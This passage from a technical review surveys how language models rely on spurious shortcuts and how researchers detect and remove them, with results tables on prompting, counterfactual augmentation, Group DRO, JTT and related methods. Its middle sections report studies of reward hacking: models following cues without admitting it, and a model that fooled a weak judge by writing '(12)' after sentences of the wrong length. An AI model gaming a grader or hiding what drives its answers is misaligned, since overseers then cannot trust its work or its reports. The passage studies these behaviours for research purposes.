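The frontier models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not significantly better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. But that comparison used only four sets of tests, so it can't rule out a modest improvement.

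These results are consistent with the fine-tuning experiments. Plunkett and colleagues instilled random preferences that the models couldn't have guessed from general knowledge, and the fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe those preferences as well as to have them. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

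### Training a model to admit a cue

A model may fail to mention a shortcut because nothing in its training rewards it for mentioning one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can increase how much the model uses hints without a matching increase in how much it discloses that use.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to admit when it follows a cue. They used seven cues that point to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. For two of these cues, they found cases where the model had followed the cue without admitting it. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write new reasoning for these cases that named the cue as the reason for the answer, then trained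 Llama on it.

They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following the cues. For comparison, they did the same with an unprepared model and with one that they had trained to ignore cues. All three ended up following the cues almost every time, but they differed greatly in how often they admitted it. These are the averages for the five cues that played no part in the preparation:

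| Preparation | Admits the cue before reinforcement learning | Admits it afterwards | Follows it without admitting it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Trained to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

In a separate run, the researchers left three cues out of both stages, and the training still carried over to them. The model followed these cues without admitting it in 15% of responses, compared with 63% for the unprepared model.

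A model could get a good score in the last column by claiming to follow a cue every time. Before reinforcement learning, the trained model falsely claimed an influence in only 3% of the cases where one of the five new cues hadn't changed its answer. By the end of reinforcement learning, it admitted a cue almost every time, but it also followed the cue almost every time, so there were hardly any cases in which an admission could be false. Its admissions also became less informative, because it tended to mention only that it had a hint, not which answer it would otherwise have given.

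The advantage of training a model to admit cues depends on rewarding it for using the shortcut. Before reinforcement learning, this training reduced the share of responses that used a cue without admitting it from 9% to 6%, while training the model to ignore cues reduced it to 2.5%. If the reward doesn't favour the shortcut, teaching the model to ignore it seems better.

The researchers also had to know the two cues in advance to create the training data. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that the new cues were fairly similar to these two, and that the method may fail for a shortcut with an unusual or complicated description.

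### Separate confessions

Another approach is to ask the model to admit to a shortcut after it has answered. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report on its last answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

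In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence of a different length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that the truth is easier to support than a lie, because the model can point to the sentence with the wrong number of words, and even a poor judge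 can check a single sentence.

This argument is less convincing for spurious shortcuts. In a confession, a model compares its answer with its instructions, but a model that relies on word overlap may not have broken any instruction it could identify. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as failing to notice a mistake, and a model could easily fail to notice that it relies on a spurious feature.

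Barak and colleagues provide some direct evidence from tests in which they gave a model's confessions to a monitor, a separate model that looks for problems. The test datasets included the influence of hints and biases. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, although confessions helped in others. They also point out that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

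### What to do with a self-report

Asking a model about its shortcuts can still be worthwhile because it takes little effort. A single question can produce several candidate shortcuts, and a wrong one wastes only the effort of testing it. After its training, Turpin and colleagues' model once wrote that it was biased towards options it had considered early. Nobody had trained it to report that bias, and the researchers don't know whether the remark was true. Reordering the same options many times would show whether their position affects the answers.

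Blandfort and Pawar's results favour showing the model the exact test questions and asking what AI agents in general would do. On a set of tests about misuse of tools and similar behaviour, this raised the correlation from 0.06 to 0.43, because models tended to deny everything when asked about themselves. If the aim is a list of things to test, it doesn't matter that the answer is about AI in general.

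A self-report is much weaker evidence. A researcher learns almost nothing about the janitor's loan from a model's statement that "I do not consider ethnicity." An admission deserves a little more weight, because models tend to describe themselves favorably, but training like Turpin and colleagues' can make admissions almost automatic.

The list of candidates will also have gaps, because a model that draws on general knowledge about AI will tend to name familiar features and miss unusual ones in its own training data. A describing model that knows only the task has the same limitation.

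## Using the description when the model answers

Researchers can put a description such as "response length is not related to quality" in the target model's prompt. They can also leave the description out and show the model examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or use the description to edit each input, removing the feature before the model answers. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so researchers can use them on models they can't train. But the shortcut also stays in the weights, which is why Sun and colleagues, in their follow-up to the 2024 method, argue that prompting only suppresses it.

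### Instructions and examples

Du and colleagues tested the first two options. For the instruction, they added GPT-4's "X is not related to Y" sentences to the end of the ordinary prompt. For the examples, they took the example the model got wrong from each counter-example pair and showed it with its correct answer. They called these *counterfactual examples*, although the examples are unedited. They ended this prompt with "Note that you should not utilize biased information to make generations" and never named the feature.

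They compared these prompts with a plain prompt, a prompt with the same number of ordinary examples, and a "known-bias" method based on biases people had already discovered. On MNLI and HANS, the known-bias method is a warning about word overlap, and on BBQ and UnQover it is an instruction not to stereotype. On the two judging sets, it is a procedure that swaps the positions of the two responses.

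| Model and prompt | Chatbot | MT-Bench | MNLI | HANS | BBQ | UnQover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-13B-chat** | | | | | | |
| Plain | 38.9 | 34.5 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 23.4 |
| Known-bias method | 42.7 | 41.2 | 67.2 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Descriptions | 40.5 | 43.3 | 67.4 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.3 |
| Ordinary examples | 40.4 | 46.9 | 66.1 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 23.1 |
| Counterfactual examples | 41.6 | 49.8 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 32.3 |
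| **Vicuna-13B** | | | | | | |
| Plain | 35.2 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 47.9 | 33.3 |
| Known-bias method | 38.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 35.2 |
| Descriptions | 39.9 | 50.0 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| Ordinary examples | 37.3 | 46.9 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 59.7 | 48.9 |
| Counterfactual examples | 39.8 | 49.4 | 69.5 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 58.5 |

The descriptions beat the plain prompt in all twelve comparisons. Against the known-bias method they won nine, tied one and lost two, and the difference was never much more than two points. This is a good result for automation, since nobody had to supply a list of known shortcuts to get the descriptions. But it is not evidence that the previously unreported shortcuts matter, because a prompt based on the known ones did nearly as well.

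Counterfactual examples did better than ordinary ones in ten of twelve comparisons, and both exceptions are on MNLI. For Llama 2, counterfactual examples raised the HANS score from 53.1 to 59.3 but lowered the MNLI score from 66.1 to 64.1. In MNLI, word overlap usually goes with the right answer, so a model that relies on it less may lose some answers it used to get right by luck. Some of the counterfactual examples may also be mislabelled, which would make them poor examples to learn from. Du and colleagues present prompting as a way to avoid the loss of accuracy on familiar data that fine-tuning tends to cause, but these examples also lowered accuracy on MNLI.

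Little of Vicuna's large gain on HANS came from the method. Counterfactual examples raised its score from 38.3% to 63.7%, but ordinary examples raised it to 62.5%. A model that always followed the overlap rule would score 50%, so Vicuna must have been making some other kind of mistake when it scored 38.3%. Perhaps it misunderstood the task or the answer format, and any examples might have corrected that.

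The two prompts with examples also differ in their last sentence, where only the counterfactual version warns against biased information. A run with ordinary examples and the same warning would have separated the effect of the counterfactual examples from that of the warning.

### How much the description contributed

The largest gain in the table is Llama 2's on UnQover, from 23.4 to 60.3, and most of it came from the wording around the description. Du and colleagues first put the discovered patterns into their own template. The result was disappointing, so they switched to the known-bias method's template, which contains the sentence "When we do not have sufficient information, we should choose the unknown option".

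| Prompt for Llama-2-13B-chat | BBQ | UnQover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.6 | 24.4 |
| Discovered patterns, "X is not related to Y" | 50.2 | 26.3 |
| Discovered patterns, known-bias template | 51.5 | 60.3 |
| Human-chosen categories, known-bias template | 51.1 | 59.4 |

(The preprint and the conference version agree on every score, but Du and colleagues give the plain UnQover score as 24.4 here and 23.4 in the main results.)

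On UnQover, the patterns added about 2 points in the original template, and changing the template added another 34. UnQover's questions cannot be answered from the text, so an instruction to choose "unknown" when information is lacking nearly gives away the answer. Replacing the human-chosen categories with the discovered patterns changed the score by 0.9 points. Using the same template for both makes their comparison fair, but it also means that the score of 60.3 is weak evidence of a description's value.

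Even this wording worked on only one of the two models. Vicuna's UnQover score rose just 2 points with it.

The "unknown" sentence might also explain why GPT-4, when given Llama 2's descriptions, improved on UnQover but lost 3.7 points on BBQ. Unlike UnQover, BBQ includes questions that the text answers, such as which of two families receives housing vouchers. A model that answers "unknown" too often would get some of these wrong. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report BBQ scores by type of question. With 3,000 test questions, the drop itself is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-4's gains on the judging sets are small enough that they could be.

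HANS gives a more detailed view because it has three parts. In all three, the second sentence contains only words from the first. In the "lexical overlap" part, those words can come in any order. In the "subsequence" part, they appear as an unbroken run in the first sentence, as in "The judge near the actor slept" and "The actor slept". In the "constituent" part, they form a complete phrase or clause of the first sentence, as in "If the actor slept, the judge ran" and "The actor slept".

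| Prompt for Llama-2-13B-chat | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.8 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Descriptions | 65.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary examples | 63.6 | 47.0 | 48.6 |
| Counterfactual examples | 74.0 | 54.8 | 49.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first part, and no prompt got the constituent part above 50%. Du and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's descriptions were not comprehensive enough. But the second sentence repeats words just as completely in all three parts, so a model that ignored overlap should have improved on all of them, provided it could work out the right answer some other way. Llama 2 may not have understood what "if" does to the clause that follows, in which case a prompt that discouraged the shortcut would not have been enough to make it answer correctly.

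Du and colleagues also found that naming more than two patterns in the prompt could lower accuracy, even when each pattern helped by itself. They therefore used only the first two patterns from the largest cluster, which left most of the discovered patterns untested in the main results. A method like *UNMASK*, which selects ten features per dataset, would produce far more than the models they tested could use, though newer models might handle a longer list.

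### Whether models obey an instruction to ignore a feature

Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and newer models follow instructions much better. But recent studies have found that telling a model to ignore race or gender works poorly.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate 60 Japanese-style CVs on a ten-point scale. Each CV appeared under twelve male and twelve female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, a small but consistent difference. The researchers then told the models to disregard the name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements.

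They found no meaningful reduction in the standardised gender effect overall. It shrank from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o, from 0.31 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.15 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-V3, but grew from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, the margins of error before and after overlap. At best, these models partly followed the instruction.

An instruction can also change answers in ways that have nothing to do with the named feature. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each decision, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and a blinded version that mentioned neither. They measured each answer in *logits*, here the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against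 "no", and compared it with the same model's answer to the blinded version. If the model had ignored race and gender, the difference would be zero.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

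Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, but the average differences between demographic groups mostly became smaller. With the redacted version, Christian and Mazor could no longer detect these differences. The answers could move further away while the differences shrank if the instructions changed the answers for everyone. Qwen, for instance, became more likely to say "yes" in general. In other cases the models overcorrected. On a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender.

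The distances in the table overstate the practical harm. An answer that moves from 4 to 8 logits is still a "yes", with its probability rising from 98% to nearly 100%. Some of the movement may also come just from including a sentence about discrimination. The differences between groups are the better measure for testing a shortcut, and on that measure the instructions helped somewhat. But asking the model for the answer it would have given without the information doesn't produce that answer.

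Older open models did worse. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports tests on Gemma and LLaMA in which the instruction "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" increased racial bias by 45% in university admissions and 137% in hiring. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical made the increase slightly larger in hiring and much larger in admissions. With other wordings, which stressed the importance of not letting demographics influence the decision, every job applicant was rejected. Rejecting everyone eliminates the gap between groups, so a researcher who measured only the gap would count this as a success.

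The setting also matters. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested four anti-bias prompts, from a short legal reminder to a detailed framework for fair hiring, both in simple settings and in realistic ones with details such as a rule that only the top 10% of candidates get an interview. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite this work as showing that anti-bias prompts are brittle in realistic settings.

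All of this evidence concerns demographic traits, which developers already train models to treat carefully, so another reminder may add little. A warning about the order or length of two responses could work better, because models may never have been warned about these. None of these studies covers the newest frontier models.

### Taking the feature out of the input

Removing the information works better than asking a model to ignore it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder, nearly all of the gender effect disappeared. However, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time because the redacted text triggered its content filter. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite earlier work in which hobbies and languages still led to bias after names were removed. If a description mentions only names, removing what it mentions would leave these other clues in place.

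Christian and Mazor gave models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which has not seen the original conversation. The model can leave race and gender out of the prompt, ask the copy for a decision and adopt its answer. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases when told to ignore the two traits and in 35% when told to answer as if it didn't know them, but almost never when told not to discriminate. Its prompts to the copy never stated race or gender outright, but a third of those written under the "ignore" instruction contained a gendered pronoun. When the copy received a properly redacted prompt, the models mostly accepted its decision.

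That requires knowing what to leave out. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) has the model judge which words are irrelevant to the answer, then suppresses the one among them that most influences the output. This raised the accuracy of two models by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for suppressing a randomly chosen irrelevant word and 0.7 for suppressing the least influential one.

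Du and colleagues' experiments lack such a control. Here, between a fifth and two-fifths of the gain could have come from suppressing any irrelevant word, and the rest from picking the right one. Suppressing three words instead of one did not increase the gain. Similarly, adding a third pattern to Llama 2's prompt did not improve its results.

### Averaging over edited versions

Some features can't be removed cleanly. One of two responses has to come first, for example, and deleting every sign of gender from a biography may leave awkward text. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, propose setting the feature to each of its possible values in turn and averaging the model's answers. They call this *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, or CTTA.

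One of their tasks is to decide whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. An editing model writes a version about a man and a version about a woman, and leaves everything else as it was. The target model classifies both. If x_s is the text x with the shortcut set to value s, and M(x_s) is the probability the target model gives to "paralegal", the final prediction is

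f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) M(x_s)

where the weights w_s add up to one. The prediction no longer depends on the person's actual gender, provided that the weights don't either.

Matton and colleagues prove several results about these weights under strong assumptions. The user must know the shortcut and all its possible values. The edits must change only the shortcut. Only the relationship between the shortcut and the label may differ between the training data and the test data. Among texts with the same label, the shortcut must be unrelated to the rest of the content. And the target model's probabilities must match the frequencies in its training data. It then follows that

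logit M(x_s) = logit f*(x) + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]

Here f*(x) is the best possible prediction from the relevant content alone, P is probability in the training data, and logit p means log(p / (1 − p)). The shortcut shifts every prediction up or down by a fixed amount that depends only on how lopsided the training data were.

For example, suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. A biography's content suggests "paralegal" with a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The shortcut multiplies these odds by 19 if the text is about a woman and divides them by 19 if it is about a man, so the model answers 99% for the woman and 17% for the man. A plain average of the two gives 58%.

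That average is on the correct side of 50% but too close to it. Matton and colleagues prove that, with any fixed weights, the method still ranks biographies in the best possible order, from least to most likely to describe a paralegal. To get the probabilities right as well, the method must weight each version by the share of training texts with the same content that had that version's value of the shortcut. In the example, 77% of such texts would be about women, and 0.77 × 99% + 0.23 × 17% comes to the correct 80%.

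The user doesn't have the training data, so CTTA estimates these shares from the probabilities the target model assigns to each version of the text. Ideally, the model would assign the woman's version 77/23 times the probability of the man's. This requires the model's probabilities for the input text to reflect the same training data as its answers. It also requires the edited versions to differ in probability only because of the shortcut. A clumsy or longer rewrite would be less probable for other reasons, so it would get too little weight.

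Matton and colleagues therefore add three checks, which need a batch of test texts but no labels. If any check fails, the method uses equal weights.

- Changing the shortcut should shift the predictions by at least 0.5 logits on average. If it doesn't, the choice of weights hardly matters.
- A typical text should not have more than 80% of its weight on the same value of the shortcut. If it does, one kind of edit may simply read more naturally.
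- The two uses of the model should agree. Biographies whose content sounds more like a paralegal's should get more weight on the woman's version, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

### Cost and results

CTTA requires no labels, training or access to the model's weights, but each input takes more work. For the biographies, Claude Opus made the edits and Claude Sonnet checked them, with one attempt at correction and five automatic tests afterwards. The target model then ran once on each version. Estimating how much weight to give each version also requires the model's probabilities for the whole input, which rules out many closed models. Weighting the versions equally avoids this requirement.

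Since the target models had 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, editing the biographies probably cost more than classifying them. Anyone who can afford to send every biography to Claude Opus could also ask it for the occupation, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The second task was to grade solutions to mathematics problems. The shortcut was a final sentence in which the user says the solution is correct, incorrect, or that they are unsure. Here a simple program can swap the sentence, so every edit is exact and takes almost no compute.

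Matton and colleagues trained six models on data with a strong shortcut and tested them on data with the relationship reversed. Some models were trained on the whole text, others only on the answer, and a third group had no extra training. The table shows the average *AUROC*, the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing would score 0.5.

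| Extra training | Task | No edits | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Chosen by the checks | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Grading | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Whole text | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Answer only | Grading | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Answer only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
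| None | Grading | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.609 | – |
| None | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.792 | – |

Without edits, most of the models ranked the examples in almost reverse order, and averaging corrected most of this error. The estimated weights were better when the models had trained on the whole text, and worse on both tasks when they had trained only on the answer. The theory predicts this, because only training on the whole text teaches a model how often each kind of text occurs. The checks usually picked the better option without any information about how a model had trained.

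The rankings look better than the decisions based on them. On the grading task, accuracy for the models trained only on the answer rose from 6.4% to 52.1%, barely above chance, while training on balanced data gave 71.5%. This is probably because of how the formula averages the three versions. In the training data, both "I think this solution is correct" and "I'm unsure" went with correct solutions, so two of the three versions push the model towards "correct". If the solution's content favours neither answer, the three versions give "correct" probabilities of 95%, 95% and 5%, which average 65%. The average drops below 50% only if the content makes "correct" less than about 13% likely. A different cut-off would recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing it would take labels or a good estimate of how many solutions are correct.

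The third group is the closest to ordinary use. In this group, averaging raised accuracy from 27.8% to 56.5% when the shortcut was the user's opinion, but only from 66.9% to 69.2% when it was gender. When gender was unrelated to occupation in the test data, the AUROC for occupation was almost the same with and without the edits (0.792 and 0.789).

Removing a shortcut lowers scores when the shortcut still works. On test data with the same relationship as the training data, the models trained on the whole text scored 0.961 on grading without edits and 0.725 with them. For occupation, the scores were 0.988 and 0.921. Llama 2's loss on MNLI may be a smaller example of this effect. Whether a shortcut is worth removing depends on how likely the relationship is to change, which the user can't learn from the model or the description.

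The biographies also favoured the method. To reverse the relationship between gender and occupation, the researchers had to create many test examples with the same editor. They used only paralegal biographies that the editor had managed to write in male, female and neutral versions, so the test leaves out text that is hard to edit.

Older remedies are special cases of the same idea. Swapping the positions of two responses and combining the verdicts amounts to CTTA with equal weights, and this was the known-bias method that beat the discovered descriptions on Chatbot for Llama 2, by 42.7 to 40.5. When a feature has two values that a program can swap, editing is so simple that there's little reason to rely on an instruction.

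Many descriptions don't identify a feature with a short list of values that can be changed without affecting the correct label. "A confident tone" has no such list, and reducing the word overlap in a sentence pair can change the correct label. Handling several shortcuts at once also takes much more computation, since two features with three values each would require nine versions of every input. Matton and colleagues chose the shortcut themselves in both of their tasks and leave combining CTTA with automatic discovery to future work.

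## Rebalancing data without naming the shortcut

Rebalancing training data is meant to prevent a model from learning a shortcut. It does not require a description of the shortcut, but most rebalancing methods still require someone to know what the shortcut is. For instance, a researcher who sorts training examples by whether they contain a negation word must already suspect that negation words are a shortcut.

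### An invented dataset

Imagine 1,000 film reviews, half negative and half positive. A *group* is a combination of a label and a feature value, so a feature with two values gives four groups.

| Group | Reviews | Kept by subsampling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word, negative | 160 | 40 | 0.63 |
| Negation word, positive | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |
| No negation word, negative | 340 | 340 | 1.18 |
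| No negation word, positive | 460 | 340 | 0.87 |

*Information gain* measures how much a feature F reveals about a label Y:

IG = H(Y) − H(Y|F)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p log₂ p over the possible labels. With 500 reviews of each kind, H(Y) is 1 bit. Among the 200 reviews with a negation word, the labels split 80% to 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.722. Among the other 800, they split 42.5% to 57.5%, which gives 0.984. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.722 + 0.8 × 0.984 = 0.931, so the information gain is about 0.07 bits.

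Even with a gain this small, a model that answered "negative" whenever a review contained a negation word and "positive" otherwise would get 620 of the 1,000 reviews right. Like the odds ratio, information gain describes only the data.

*Subsampling* discards reviews until the word no longer predicts the label. Dropping 120 negative reviews with a negation word and 120 positive reviews without one leaves 760 reviews and reduces the information gain to zero. A stricter version cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which would leave 160.

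*Reweighting* keeps all the reviews. Each one gets the weight

w = P(y) P(f) / P(y, f)

which is the share its group would have if the word and the label were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. For positive reviews with a negation word, that is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.04 = 2.5. The weighted counts become 100, 100, 400 and 400.

Both methods remove only what the word predicts by itself, so a model can still learn that "not good" is negative and "not bad" is positive. The drawback of reweighting is that 40 reviews now count two and a half times each, including any that an annotator mislabelled.

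### Group DRO

The size of a group doesn't show how hard it is to learn, so weights based on size can fail. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides MNLI into six groups, by its three labels and whether the second sentence contains a negation word. The smallest group, entailment pairs with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. BERT scored 66.4% on its worst group after ordinary training and 64.8% when the researchers sampled all groups equally often. They suspect that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

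Their alternative is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a running weight for each group. After each example, it raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and scales the training step by the group's weight. A small group that the model already handles well therefore loses influence. Accuracy on the worst MNLI group rose to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

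Fixed weights can't always achieve the same result. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example case where the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

Group DRO also fails if the model memorises its training data. When the researchers trained BERT for longer, its accuracy on its worst group was 99% in training but only 66.4% on new examples. Almost no loss was left in any group, so the method had no high-loss group to prioritise. Stopping the training early solved the problem on MNLI. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes more generally that very large models may memorise the examples that contradict a shortcut instead of learning the relevant features.

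Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and validation examples with group labels to decide when to stop training. The validation labels may matter more. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models, and less during training.

### Just Train Twice

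*Just Train Twice*, or JTT (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), uses a model's errors in place of group labels. It first trains a model briefly in the ordinary way and collects every training example the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times. The idea is that a briefly trained model will have learned the easy shortcut, so its errors will include many examples where the shortcut fails.

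Choosing the number of repetitions is difficult, as the invented reviews show. Suppose the first model used only the negation word. It would misclassify the 40 positive reviews with a negation word and the 340 negative reviews without one. If each misclassified review were counted about 2.3 times, negative reviews would make up 63% of the reviews with a negation word and 63% of those without, so the word would no longer predict the label. If each were counted 4 times, the shares would be 50% and 75%, and the *absence* of a negation word would predict a negative review.

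Average accuracy can't show which settings are right, because the shortcut still works on ordinary data. Liu and colleagues therefore chose their settings using validation examples with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the spurious feature. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, below the 47.2% they report for ordinary training. The labelled validation set can be small, since 119 images were enough on Waterbirds, but half that number was not.

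### Deep Feature Reweighting

*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) is based on the observation that a model that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the relevant features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested a classifier trained only on photographs in which bird and background matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

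DFR therefore trains a model normally on all the data, discards the last layer, and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Only this small set needs group labels. The researchers repeated the retraining with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting layers to use more of the labelled data.

This method can't recover a feature that the network has lost. In the paper's tests with artificial images, it worked poorly when the spurious feature was much simpler than the relevant one and predicted the label perfectly. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and they report significant gains from retraining on features selected from all layers.

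### Product of experts

A *product of experts* combines the main model with a bias-only model, which has learned only the shortcut. If p is the main model's probability for an answer and b is the bias-only model's, the combined probability is proportional to p × b. Training improves the combined prediction but changes only the main model, which researchers then use by itself.

In the invented dataset, a bias-only model that sees just the negation word would give "negative" a probability of 80% when the word is present. Suppose the main model still gives each label 50%. On a negative review with the word, the combined model gives the right label 80%, so the correction to the main model has a strength of 0.2. On a positive review with the word, it gives the right label only 20%, so the correction has a strength of 0.8. The 160 negative reviews push the main model toward "negative" with a total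 strength of 160 × 0.2 = 32, and the 40 positive reviews push it toward "positive" with 40 × 0.8 = 32. These cancel out, so the corrections don't teach the main model to associate the word with either label.

The version in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) requires people to know the shortcut in advance. For HANS, the bias-only model was a simple classifier that used five measures of how similar the words in the two sentences are. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.9% on HANS and fell from 84.2% to 83.0% on MNLI. Using the bias-only model just to give more weight to the examples it got wrong worked slightly better on HANS (69.2%), although results varied a lot between runs.

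Reweighting did much worse in another test. Clark and colleagues gave MNLI pairs an extra token that almost always ruled out one of the two wrong labels. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal and had little effect. Accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with the product of experts.

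The product of experts assumes that, among examples with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the input. When Clark and colleagues broke this assumption, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction. In effect, it used the shortcut in reverse, giving the label suggested by the added token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would have given 33%.

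*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to know the shortcut. Its bias-only model was TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters and was trained on the same data as the main model. The researchers expected such a small model to learn mainly shortcuts, and its accuracy was only 0.4% on HANS pairs where the answer is no. Training BERT with it raised BERT's accuracy on those pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%. But BERT's accuracy on pairs where the answer is yes fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, so the overall gain on HANS was only about 6 points. BERT also lost 3 points on MNLI.

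### How the methods compare

The 2022 paper on DFR collected results for BERT that give a fair picture of how the methods performed at the time. Every method except ordinary training used validation examples with group labels.

| Method | Group labels used to train the model | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | All training examples | 68.9 | – |
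| Just Train Twice | None | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Validation examples | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | All training examples | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Idrissi and colleagues report that simple balancing matches more complex methods, but subsampling did not match them here on MNLI, possibly because cutting all six groups to 1,521 examples would leave about 4% of the data. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels alone does about as well as Group DRO, so much of the gain there may come from correcting for the rarity of toxic comments rather than from removing a shortcut.

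Korakakis and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025, again with BERT and with five runs of each method. Their own method, InterpoLL, uses a small model's errors to identify minority examples. It then blends the internal representation of each majority example with that of a minority example that has the same label.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | MNLI stress tests | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
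| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 63.1 | 69.5 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 69.9 |
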